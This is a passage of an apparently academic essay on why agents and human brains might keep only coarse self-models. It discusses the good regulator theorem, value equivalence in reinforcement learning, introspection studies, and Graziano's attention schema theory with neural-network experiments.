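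"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that the brain must model its environment and that neurology could build on this. The claim about the brain holds "so far as" it is successful and efficient, and a regulator with unnecessary complexity can be just as successful without being a model in the paper's sense.

Critics have mainly objected to the word "model". In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle. This constant angle counts as a function of the hole's position, but the putter does not represent the hole or anything else. Thobani proposes that a genuine model makes predictions about the target that the agent can use to guide its actions.

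Control engineers later developed a stricter result, the internal model principle. In the version Thobani discusses, different states of the outside disturbance must correspond to different states of the controller, which rules out the fixed putter. His counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring. Its length follows the height of the ground under the wheel, so it meets the criteria, but hardly anyone would call it a model of the terrain.

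Conant and Ashby's proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. A regulator that only copied the state it received would count as a model of it. Low entropy is a poor measure of success, because a regulator can reliably produce a bad outcome. Harwood repeats the example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350°F. By the same standard, a flag wired backwards, which slowed the computer in exactly the wrong cases, would be a perfect regulator. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the theorem rests on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings, and that it does not seem immediately useful for neural networks.

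Many controllers also work by feedback, which fits the theorem badly. In the comments on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objects that a thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome, but not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby had considered such cases. Their example was a cow, whose brain raises heat production after its blood has cooled but also reacts to cold air on the skin before the blood cools. They regarded correction after the event as inferior and said that their theorem covers both methods. Kennaway would reply that correction after the event is often good enough and needs very little information. For example, an animal can rest when it feels tired without knowing what made it tired.

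The theorem therefore gives no support to detailed self-models, because a regulator has to distinguish only the states that require different responses. In the eight-core example, the flag satisfies the theorem by mapping 256 patterns to two responses. But the theorem does not rule out detail. A computer that logged all eight cores but acted only on the count would also satisfy it, because "simplest" in the proof refers to the randomness of the response, not to how much the regulator stores. The only reason to prefer a coarse self-model is that a detailed one uses more resources.

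*The attention schema theory* presents Graziano's argument that the brain almost certainly has a model of its own attention, because attention is complex and variable, the brain has to control it, and efficient control requires an internal model. Thobani lists a later paper by Graziano and his colleagues among the works that cite the good regulator theorem or the internal model principle, but neither result can show that the brain almost certainly has such a model. A model of attention may well be useful. For example, a dieter who knows that desserts will hold their attention can stand somewhere else. But whether the brain benefits from such a model has to be settled by experiments.

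### Newer versions of the theorem

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replaced the old idea of a model with one based on beliefs. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting points, it and its environment stay forever within a chosen set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environmental states compatible with successful regulation and treat that list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with the agent's actions and the signals it receives, except that the agent may forget things it no longer needs.

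The theorem of Virgo and colleagues applies to every good regulator, including merely adequate ones, so the model an observer attributes to a regulator may be trivial. For example, a doorstop regulates a door, and an observer can interpret it as always believing that everything is as it should be. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with each clue. They place most systems of interest somewhere between the two. They also stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, so the theorem does not show that anything inside the agent functions as a model.

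Their result is hard to use as a proof that agents must have self-models. It covers an organism that regulates its own body temperature, but the beliefs it attributes to that organism are about the environment. To attribute beliefs about the body, an observer has to move the boundary between agent and environment, for instance by treating the brain as the agent and the rest of the body as its environment. This seems reasonable for hunger or balance, but it is less clear where to draw the boundary when a brain monitors its own thinking.

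Wentworth asked when a regulator has to store a real model. In his version, the regulator gets some information early and the rest later, and the later information determines which decision it faces. It must store as little as possible from the first round while still making the best decision every time. If the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in what it might have learned could matter, its memory has to hold everything the early information implies about the state of the system. For example, a computer that might have to diagnose any of its cores would need to keep the whole log.

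Varied demands therefore favour more detailed self-information. Wentworth's conditions are strict, though, because the regulator has to decide optimally, however much memory that takes, and the early information has to be gone by the time it is needed. Information about oneself is often still available. A hot core is usually still hot a moment later, and a person can check whether a knee hurts when the question comes up. An agent can manage with a coarse standing summary if it can look more closely when needed, although it then has to maintain the ability to do so.

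Ruffini's *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2026) describes the original theorem as proven only in limited settings and offers a version that measures regulation by how much simpler the regulator makes the world's output. The result relates this simplification to how much information the regulator and the world are likely to share. Success at a demanding job would then be evidence of a richer model than success at an easy one.

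### World models that keep only what planning needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, agents learn from rewards. Many of these agents plan with a world model, which predicts what will happen and what reward will follow if the agent takes a given action. Engineers usually train the model to predict everything as accurately as possible before the agent plans with it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should use it to model what it needs for planning.

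Planning of this kind works by repeated updating. The agent starts with a guess v about how good each situation is in the long run. It improves the guess for a situation s by adding the immediate reward to the guessed worth of the situation that follows:

new v(s) = average of [ reward + γ × v(next situation) ]

The number γ is less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The average is over the actions that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) might select and over what might happen next. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy in a given set and every guess in a given set. The agent can then use the simpler model without changing these updates.

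If an agent plays a game where only the ball's position affects the score, a model that ignores the crowd can be value equivalent to a perfect one. But Grimm and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict events as accurately as its capacity allows can use up that capacity on the crowd and fail to be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model of the same size exists. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that, at equal capacity, models trained with planning in mind can outperform conventional ones. Grimm and colleagues think value equivalence also helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games using a model it built itself.

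The range of tasks matters as much here as it did for the cores. Each policy or guess that the agent might need rules out some of the simplified models. In a world with ten situations and two actions, a full account of what leads to what has 180 adjustable numbers. If the agent needs only two policies and five guesses, up to 100 of those numbers can remain free. If it needs two policies and ten guesses, none can remain free and only the true model is left, provided that no policy or guess is a combination of the others. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the set of adequate models shrinks as tasks are added, until only a perfect description remains.

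Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, joined value equivalence to rate-distortion theory. Their method can look for the simplest model that keeps the agent's losses within a chosen limit, or for the best model that fits a limited capacity. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one of their guarantees. Over K attempts at a task, each H steps long, the expected total shortfall in reward is at most

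√(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

where D is the amount of error the agent tolerates in its model, R(D) is the number of bits it then has to learn, and Γ is a constant that relates lost reward to information gained. A cruder model makes the first part smaller, because the agent has less to learn, and the second part larger, because the errors keep hurting. The second part grows in proportion to K and the first only with its square root. The balance therefore shifts towards detail for an agent that will use its model for a long time. The formula is only an upper limit on the shortfall, so it suggests this without proving it.

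These results concern models of an environment, and none of these researchers tested a self-model. The mathematics would be the same if the situations were states of the agent's own body or memory. An agent with a few fixed tasks could then do perfectly well with a crude self-model, while an agent that might face almost any task would need a nearly complete one. Humans are versatile compared with other animals, which counts against the second premise. But most of that versatility is in dealing with the world, and a person can learn chess, farming and surgery without needing to learn anything new about their own neurons.

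### Where detail pays

Repair is the clearest exception to the second premise. A mechanic who has to replace a core needs more detail than the flag provides. But living bodies do most of their repairs without any central knowledge of mechanism. Skin closes over a cut because cells near the wound respond to local signals, and the injured person needs to know only that it hurts and where. A patient can also rely on a surgeon who has studied other people's bodies. Repair is therefore a good reason for detailed information to exist somewhere, but a weaker reason for the damaged agent to store it.

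Learning can use more detail. When a complicated action goes wrong, the learner has to find out which part was at fault, and "the toss was too low" helps a tennis player much more than "that was a bad serve". Artificial neural networks are an extreme example, because the usual training method calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The training process uses this information, but the finished network need not keep any of it. An agent that keeps learning throughout its life has more use for such information than one that has stopped learning.

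An agent that modifies itself, like the programs Minsky discussed that make themselves more powerful, needs some account of how it is built. Much of that account could be a fixed description, like the source code that a quine contains. But to make itself faster, a program also needs to know where it is slow, just as Google's engineers needed to know where search was slow.

Another of Minsky's warnings counts against his own argument. Writing about computer programs, he thought it always dangerous to give up responsibility for understanding how our wishes will be carried out, because the more freedom we give a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. He also described people as steering their own minds with symbols and leaving the means to parts they do not understand, so the same danger should apply to them. Someone who cannot tell whether a decision came from good reasons or a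 bad mood will sometimes act on the mood. A modest amount of extra information about the causes of their decisions could clearly change what they do. Whether it would be worth the resources is hard to say, because nobody has measured the benefit or the resources needed.

### Designs that are only good enough

The price formula gives the best summary, whereas natural selection favours whatever does better than the existing alternatives. The vertebrate eye, for example, has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina, but vertebrates see well enough with the worse arrangement. An inherited self-model could similarly differ from the best one, either by keeping useless detail that never did enough harm to disappear or by lacking useful detail that would have taken few resources to add.

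Conant and Ashby similarly rejected the habit of assuming that whatever the brain does must be right. They compared it to an old attitude towards the heart, from before engineers knew enough about pumping to say what a heart ought to do and to measure how well it does it. A theory of efficient self-models likewise gives a standard for judging human self-knowledge, so it cannot assume that human self-knowledge meets that standard. Without that assumption, however, the theory has less to build on, because the theorem that Virgo and colleagues prove for adequate regulators is so weak that it also applies to a doorstop.

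How much this weakens the third premise depends on the size of the waste. In the slowing-down task, with a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the flag scores 0.905 after the penalty and the log scores 0.2, a difference large enough for almost any kind of selection to favor the flag. The ideal summary for that task is a flag that is wrong about once in a thousand times, but it beats the perfect flag by only about 0.0001, so we shouldn't expect evolution or an engineer to find it.

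A rule of thumb in population genetics is that selection cannot reliably act on an advantage or disadvantage much smaller than one divided by the number of breeding individuals, because chance has a larger effect. With ten thousand breeding individuals, a common estimate for much of human prehistory, the limit is about 0.01%. The cable reporting on every neuron in the cortex would use about 2% of the brain's energy, or about 0.4% of the body's energy at rest. Even if each extra percent of energy use lowered reproductive success by only 0.1%, the loss would be 0.04%, four times the limit. A monitor that used a hundredth as much energy would fall well below the limit, so selection could not reliably remove it if it were useless, or favour it if its benefits were equally slight.

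The third premise is therefore much easier to defend for extensive self-monitoring than for the modest improvements that sceptics have in mind. Selection can also act only on variants that have already arisen. A brain circuit that let people know when they had formed a belief might need several changes at once, each useless without the others. If so, people could lack it simply because no ancestor ever had it.

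## Simplified self-models in the human brain

If the argument from limited resources applies to people, their self-knowledge should be detailed where detail helps them act and sparse elsewhere. Psychologists have found many gaps in people's self-knowledge. It is harder to say whether those gaps are where the argument predicts, since an efficient agent would still know whatever was both useful and easy to monitor.

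### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements and choices. In their best-known experiment, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people had carried over a habit of looking at everything before deciding, which favours the items they see last.

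In another experiment, people mistook an effect for a cause. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, and they insisted that these had lowered their opinion of him. But these features were much the same in both interviews, so their low opinion of him must have made the features irritating.

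Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own reactions using everyday theories about what usually causes what. They tested this by having students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet 86% of the students who had read it thought it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same. Those who had read the description apparently knew no more about its effect than those who only imagined reading it, as one would expect if neither group had privileged access to the causes of their reactions.

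The evidence is less sweeping than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, arguing that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. In the stockings study, for example, no single shopper could have discovered the effect of position by looking inward, because it shows up only when one compares many choices, as Nisbett and Wilson did with 52 shoppers.

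Not knowing the cause of a choice is sometimes harmless, as when someone picks the right-hand pair from four identical pairs of stockings. But the same bias toward the right-hand item also appeared, more weakly, when 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, where it could have led them to a worse one. Nisbett and Wilson also describe experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. However the experimenters phrased the question, participants denied that the other people had affected them. A person who knew about this tendency could deliberately override it, so the missing information would be control-relevant. The resource argument can still explain why people lack this information if detecting the tendency by introspection would take a lot of resources, but nobody has shown that it would.

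People do better at describing how they weigh up options. In a typical study, participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in attributes such as the price, size and location of a flat. The researchers work out which weights best fit the choices, then compare them with the weights that participants say they used. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, which is about how parents choose schools, puts the usual correlation between stated weights and weights obtained in other ways at 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly described their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Decision scientists who tried to predict the results greatly underestimated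 how well participants knew their own weights.

These findings fit the prediction fairly well. A person who knows that they care more about location than size can tell an estate agent so, or notice when they are about to break their own rule. But a correlation of 0.57 means the stated weights account for only about a third of the variation in the fitted ones, and a correlation of 0.86 means they account for about three quarters.

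### Misjudging current experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further. In a 2008 paper, *The Unreliability of Naïve Introspection*, he argues that people are poor judges even of their current experience, even when they are calm and paying attention. In a passage quoted in Bayne's *Introspective Insecurity*, he writes that we make "gross, enduring mistakes about even the most basic features" of our current conscious experience.

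One of Schwitzgebel's examples is that many people suppose they see a broad area in front of them clearly, with some blurring at the sides. He suggests checking this with a test that Dennett had used, in which you keep your eyes on a point straight ahead, hold an unseen playing card out to one side, and move it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised at how close it has to come before they can name the card. He also asks readers to picture the front of their house and say how much of it they picture in detail at one time, and many are unsure. Emotions can be just as hard to judge. Schwitzgebel describes denying that he was angry about doing the dishes when his wife could see from his face that he was.

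Bayne finds the case for pessimism powerful, but thinks it tends to blur the ability to tell an experience apart from others, as when someone picks out an itch and wishes it would stop, with the ability to classify the experience correctly. Schwitzgebel's examples mostly concern classification rather than level of detail, so they are better evidence of errors in human self-models than of coarseness. In the playing card example, people think their vision is more detailed than it is, and a need to save resources does not obviously explain that mistake.

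Bayne also remarks that it would be odd if we had acquired a mental capacity that routinely led us astray. Like the third premise of the resource argument, this appeals to design pressure, but here the pressure favours accuracy. The argument is strongest where mistakes have consequences. People who misjudge where a pain is soon find out, but overestimating the clarity of their side vision does little harm, because they move their eyes when they need to see something. Schwitzgebel suggests that we may trust our introspection only because "no-one ever scolds us for getting it wrong". Failing to notice anger is harder to explain this way, because people who don't know they are angry cannot allow for it before they speak.

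### How well confidence tracks accuracy

People are more reliable when they judge whether they have just got something right. Psychologists test this by giving people a long series of small decisions, such as which of two patches is brighter, and asking after each one how sure they are. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

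Suppose that Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Anna is sure about 56 of her right answers and 9 of her wrong ones. Ben is sure about only 35 of his right answers and none of his wrong ones. Anna is more confident overall, a difference in style that researchers call bias. Sensitivity can be measured as the probability that a person was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about accuracy, and a score of 1 means that the person was more confident about every right answer than about any wrong one.

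The chance that Anna is sure about the right answer and unsure about the wrong one is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Ties happen 38% of the time and count half, adding 0.19, so she scores 0.75. Ben's score is 0.5 plus half of 0.5, which is also 0.75. Their confidence is equally informative, although Ben says he is sure far less often.

One problem with this score is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Researchers therefore also calculate what level of performance would produce confidence ratings as informative as the person's, if the ratings drew on exactly the same evidence as the answers. They divide this by the person's actual performance. A ratio of 1 means that no useful information was lost between the answer and the confidence rating. In simple perceptual tasks, people typically score somewhat below 1 but far above 0. Another solution is to adjust the difficulty for each person,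 as Stephen Fleming and his colleagues did in 2010 with a visual task. They kept each of 32 people right about 71% of the time and found that some people's confidence was still much more informative than others'. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023) recommends methods of this kind for the research programme that Kammerer and Frankish proposed, because they can separate introspective ability from both bias and skill at the task.

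Confidence fits the prediction well because it compresses whatever the brain did to reach an answer into roughly one number. People can use that number to decide whether to act, look again or ask someone else. The small betting network that Dołęga describes applies the same idea on a smaller scale. We cannot tell from the experiments whether a richer report would have used too many resources or whether brains never developed one.

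### Hunger and fatigue as summaries

Hunger is a similar summary of the state of the body. An empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and nerves signal how far the stomach has stretched. The brain combines these signals with others, and the person just feels more or less hungry. Like the flag for the eight processor cores, this feeling is enough to choose an action, in this case whether to eat.

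The distinctions people feel tend to match the actions available to them. Thirst feels different from hunger, and food does little for a person who needs water. Animals that run short of salt develop an appetite specifically for salt. By contrast, people cannot feel how much sugar their liver has stored, and it is hard to think of anything they would do with that information that hunger does not already prompt.

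The feeling of fatigue is a summary that can mislead. During waking hours a substance called adenosine builds up in the brain and contributes to sleepiness. Caffeine blocks the receptors that detect it, so a person feels more awake without having slept. A finer self-model might distinguish being rested from having the signal blocked, but people had little need for that distinction before they began to consume caffeine.

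Hunger and fatigue also support the earlier suggestion that detailed information stays local while summaries are shared more widely. The body uses precise information about its chemistry to adjust digestion, blood sugar and hormone levels, mostly without the person feeling anything. These processes therefore use far more detailed information about the body than the person has.

### Graziano's theory of the attention schema

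The most developed theory of a simplified self-model in the brain is Graziano's attention schema theory. It starts from attention, which it defines as a competition among signals in the brain. The winning signals grow stronger, suppress their rivals, and have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. A stimulus can win by itself, as a sudden bang does, or people can direct their attention, as when they look for their keys and ignore everything else on the table.

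The second step is that a brain controls its attention better if it has a model of that attention. As noted earlier, the good regulator theorem can't show that the brain must have such a model, so the theory needs other support. Graziano compares controlling attention to controlling an arm. To move an arm well, the brain keeps track of where it is and predicts how it will respond to a command. According to *The attention schema theory*, people have trouble moving an arm accurately, or even holding it still, when they can't see it and the nerves that carry sensation from it are numb.

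*Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) describes the brain's model of the arm as rich in detail but incomplete. The model includes the arm's shape, the ways its joints can bend, its inertia, and the fact that a certain movement would bring the hand into the stomach. It does not include the points where individual muscles attach, the shape of the bones, or the proteins that make muscles contract. The brain seems to have no model at all of some other processes. For example, blood flows through the brain in a complicated, constantly changing pattern, but people cannot sense it and know about it only from science.

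According to Graziano, a model of attention would include whether something grabbed attention or the person directed it, how fast it moves, how broad and intense it is, whether a distraction is drawing it away, and how it is likely to affect memory and decisions. The model would leave out how attention works physically, including the neurons, the synapses, the competition among signals and the pathways that carry them. *The attention schema theory* argues that the brain has no functional use for those details, which is the second premise of the resource argument applied to one case.

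If thought and speech can draw on the attention schema, a person who attends to an apple can report its colour and shape and also that they are aware of it. On Graziano's account, this awareness is how the schema depicts attention, and it seems non-physical because the schema leaves out the physical mechanism. Other philosophers and scientists dispute this.

Some evidence from people fits the theory. Attention and reported awareness usually go together, but a very faint stimulus can draw a person's attention even though they report not seeing it. In such cases, according to *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (Graziano, 2022), people cannot keep their attention on the stimulus when it matters, suppress it when it distracts them, or learn to shift their attention away from it in a particular direction. Graziano infers that their model of attention has failed to register the shift, so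 they cannot control their attention. However, the signal might simply be too weak to produce awareness or support control, without any model being involved. Patients with damage around the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain, lose awareness of things on the opposite side of space and can hardly direct their attention there.

### Two principles about the brain's models

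In the same 2022 paper, Graziano presents the theory as an application of two general principles. The first is that any information that comes out of a brain must have been in it. So people who believe and say that they have experiences must have information in their brains that describes them as having experiences, whether or not the description is correct.

The second principle is that the brain's models are never accurate. Graziano's evolutionary explanation is that simplified representations give an animal an advantage because it can compute them quickly and with little energy. His example is white light, a mixture of many wavelengths that the visual system represents as high brightness with little colour. Learning the physics does not change how it looks. Graziano's *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* says the brain's models are "quick-and-dirty" because the brain has to keep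 updating them in real time. *From Sponge to Human* (Graziano and Webb, 2017) describes the attention schema as accurate enough to be useful "but not so accurate as to waste processing resources".

These statements come close to the resource argument, but none of the three papers estimates the time or energy saved. The second principle covers both coarse and false self-models. The visual system's model is coarse because it represents many different mixtures of light as the same white. Someone who concludes from this that white light is pure also has a false model.

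Graziano gives an example of a false model that may be useful. When people look at a face gazing at an object, their brains produce a faint signal of movement from the face to the object, as if the eyes gave off beams. The signal activates a brain area that processes motion and leaves a measurable after-effect. People are unaware of it, yet it makes them more likely to expect the object to tip over. It disappears when they believe the person is blindfolded or paying attention to something else. Graziano suggests that it helps people keep track of who is attending to what, much as arrows on a diagram would. If he is right, the brain keeps this false model because reusing a motion signal is a convenient way to mark attention. Saving resources alone would have led the brain to leave the movement out.

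How much the attention schema saves depends on its size, and Graziano concedes that the part describing the current state of attention would be "extremely complex". Attention spreads over many places, objects, thoughts and memories at once, to different degrees, and keeps changing. The schema would also have to predict how attention will move next and what effects it will have. Graziano calls the model simplified because it leaves out the mechanism of attention, not because it is small.

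So the attention schema, if it exists, might represent states of attention in fine detail without representing neurons at all. This fits the second premise, because the schema is detailed where detail guides action. It gives less support to the idea that limited resources keep self-models coarse, since the brain would be devoting substantial resources to this one.

Limited resources explain why the schema has no running record of which neurons are winning. The schema also lacks the fact that attention is a competition among cells, but this is better explained by that fact being useless, since it would take little space to store, like a program's source code.

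Graziano and Webb add that one brain may have several attention schemas. The superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old structure that turns the eyes and head towards whatever stands out, might need only a simple model of where it is pointing. The cortex would need a richer one because it also directs attention to memories and thoughts. This is a proposal, not an established finding, but it fits the idea that a model's level of detail depends on what it is used for.

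### Testing the attention schema in neural networks

Researchers can use small artificial networks to test whether a model of attention helps to control attention. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a network with three layers of 200 artificial neurons to play a game on a grid of ten by ten cells. A ball falls from the top row to the bottom in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the network moves a paddle to catch it. Random noise turns each cell black half the time, except inside a "spotlight" of three by three cells, so the network has to keep the spotlight on the ball to see it properly.

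The attention schema was a second grid that showed only the position of the spotlight, not that of the ball. At each step, the network won half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. At the end, it won two points if it caught the ball and lost two if it missed. The network also had a memory of everything it had seen in the current game.

After 150,000 training games, networks with the schema scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, meaning the spotlight covered the ball on about 8.5 of the 10 steps. They scored about 0.8 out of 2 for catching, equivalent to 70% of balls. When Wilterson and Graziano blanked out the schema in a trained network, its scores fell sharply, but that could have happened because the network had come to rely on it. They therefore trained networks without a schema from the beginning, and these reached only about 0.4 for tracking,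 or 5.4 steps out of 10. Yet those networks had all the information they needed, because the clear patch in the noise already showed where the spotlight was.

This last result complicates the premise that self-monitoring uses scarce resources. The networks without a schema would have had to work out the position of their own spotlight from a noisy picture, but a ready-made record spared the other networks that work. A self-model can therefore save computation as well as use it. However, Wilterson and Graziano built the record into the networks, which gave up nothing to have it.

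Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, asked whether a network would develop a schema without having one built in. They changed the game slightly, used a different learning method and removed the memory of earlier steps. They also gave the network a second grid containing a black square, which it could move freely. The only link between the square and the spotlight was that both began each game in the same place.

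| Network | Tracking (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the movable square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same network, square moving at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same network, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with an exact copy of the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The network had learned to use the square as a rough marker of its own attention. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to guess which of 64 positions the spotlight was in. This second network was right 60% of the time from the picture alone and 81% when it was also given the square. The square was often in a different column from the spotlight, but an exact copy of the spotlight did not improve the score, because the picture already supplied part of the answer and the network needed only hints for the rest.

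The schema was most useful when the noise turned half the cells black. Piefke and colleagues measured its usefulness by how much the score dropped when the square moved at random. With no noise, the network can see the ball anywhere. When the noise turns every cell outside the spotlight black, the spotlight's position is obvious because it is the only clear patch. A schema is therefore most useful when attention matters and the network cannot easily tell where it is attending. The researchers trained only one network at each noise level, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain.

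A model of attention may also help agents deal with one another. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Agents with such a model, called an attention schema, were better at judging what other agents were attending to, and their own attention was easier for others to judge. Pairs of agents that had to predict each other to paint a scene together also did better when they had a schema. Simply making the networks more complex did not produce the same improvement. If the same is true of people, one benefit of modelling one's own attention is being predictable to others, and counting only the benefits for self-control would underestimate the total benefit.

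These experiments are good evidence that information about its own attention can help an agent control it. Graziano goes further in his 2022 paper, concluding that human brains must have an attention schema since they control attention well. The results of Piefke and colleagues make that inference look too quick, because a schema made little difference at some levels of noise. They also suggest that a larger network or one with a memory might infer the state of its attention without help. Memory was not enough for the networks that Wilterson and Graziano trained, but those were tiny compared with a brain. The network without a square may also have had too little training, since Piefke and colleagues stopped training it after about as many rounds as the network with one had needed, when it had not yet mastered the game.

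The experiments provide much less evidence about resources. In both ball games the networks could use the second grid without penalty, so training did not push them to use less of it. The learned marker did show that partial information can be as good as a full copy, which supports the second premise, but its coarseness was partly the researchers' choice, since they fixed its size and allowed it only three moves. When the noise turned every cell black and the schema was hardly needed, the square still carried information about the spotlight, because there was no pressure to remove it.

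The same game could test the resource argument directly if the experimenters deducted points for each bit stored in the schema. Recording which of the 64 positions the spotlight is in takes six bits. In the version used by Piefke and colleagues, the spotlight moves down one row at every step, so a network that tracked the number of steps would need to store only the column, which takes three bits, or just the left or right half of the grid, which takes one. If the argument is right, then as the deduction rose, networks would first stop storing the row, then record the column less precisely, and at some point stop using the schema.

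## Other explanations of poor self-knowledge

People lack much of the self-knowledge that the resource argument predicts they will lack. This supports the argument only if other explanations fit the facts less well, and there are at least six. If limited resources are the reason, people should be ignorant of facts about themselves that are useless or take too much effort to learn, whether or not those facts are embarrassing. The other explanations predict somewhat different patterns of ignorance and error, so evidence can in principle distinguish between them.

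### Mind-reading turned on oneself

Psychologists use the term mind-reading for the everyday ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In *How we know our own minds*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) argues that people learn about their own beliefs, wishes and decisions by applying this ability to themselves. Someone who has just cut a third slice of cake might conclude that they were hungrier than they thought, much as their host would. They also have evidence that the host lacks, such as their inner speech, bodily feelings and mental images, but they interpret it with the same ability.

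Self-knowledge could feel immediate even if it were inferred from indirect evidence, so the fact that it does not usually feel like detective work is only a weak objection to this account. Kammerer and Frankish illustrate this with an imaginary creature that cannot detect its emotions directly. Part of its brain monitors its raised voice, its rapid gestures and the frightened reactions of others. When these signs indicate anger, the creature sees the colour red, and so becomes aware of its anger as vividly and immediately as it would of a colour.

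If Carruthers is right, people should misjudge themselves in much the same ways as observers misjudge them. The readers of the Updike passage did, since they were no better at judging its effect on them than people who only imagined reading it. His theory also predicts that anything that interferes with mind-reading should interfere with self-knowledge.

Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, tested this with 25 autistic children and adolescents, who tend to find mind-reading harder, and 25 others of similar age and IQ. The participants made simple visual choices, such as which of two patches was the lighter blue. In one task they then reported how confident they were, and in another they placed a high or low bet on their answer. The autistic group's confidence matched their accuracy less well, but their bets were as good as the other group's.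 Adults who did a mind-reading task at the same time also had less accurate confidence but unaffected bets. A third experiment added other distracting tasks to rule out an effect of distraction in general.

Nicholson and colleagues suggest that people can bet well without knowing how certain they are. An easy choice goes smoothly, which feels pleasant, and people in a good mood take more risks. Monkeys also bet well on their own choices, and some researchers have concluded from this that monkeys know when they are uncertain. If the good feeling is enough to explain the bets, they are not evidence that monkeys know this.

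Other results fit less well. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that students with more autistic traits placed less accurate bets, with similar results in a sample of the general population. But adults with an autism diagnosis were as accurate as a matched comparison group, though slower. Their accuracy could be explained if betting does not need mind-reading, but then the link with autistic traits in the other two samples needs a different explanation.

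The mind-reading account is also only partly a rival, because it describes how people come to know their own minds, while the resource argument concerns why they have no better method. Using one system to understand both other people's minds and one's own saves tissue, so limited resources could explain why no separate faculty for self-knowledge evolved. Carruthers used this kind of reasoning in a 2008 paper about why people assume that they know their own minds directly. He suggested that the mind-reading system treats minds as transparent to their owners because allowing for people's mistakes about themselves would complicate its work without making it much more reliable.

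### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. He and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in a 2011 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Liars risk giving themselves away through nervousness or the strain of keeping a story straight. People who believe their own falsehoods avoid both, and may get a milder punishment if someone finds out, because an honest mistake is easier to forgive. Unwarranted confidence can also win people friends, partners and followers.

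This account predicts errors that serve the person who makes them, especially when that person has someone to persuade. In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published two experiments with 688 people that tested this prediction. After a difficult mental task, they told half the participants that they could earn money by convincing others face to face that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident about their results, even in their private estimates. The experimenters also shifted people's confidence with partly random feedback, and the people whose confidence rose were more persuasive. Limited resources do not explain why expecting to persuade others would change people's private opinions of their own performance.

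The psychologist Simine Vazire found a similar pattern in a 2010 study that compared students' self-ratings with their friends' ratings and with tests. The students judged their own anxiety better than their friends did, but the friends were better judges of the students' intelligence and creativity. Self-knowledge was therefore worse for the traits that people most like to think they have. Minsky (2005) remarked in *The Self* that people's models of their friends are often better than their models of themselves.

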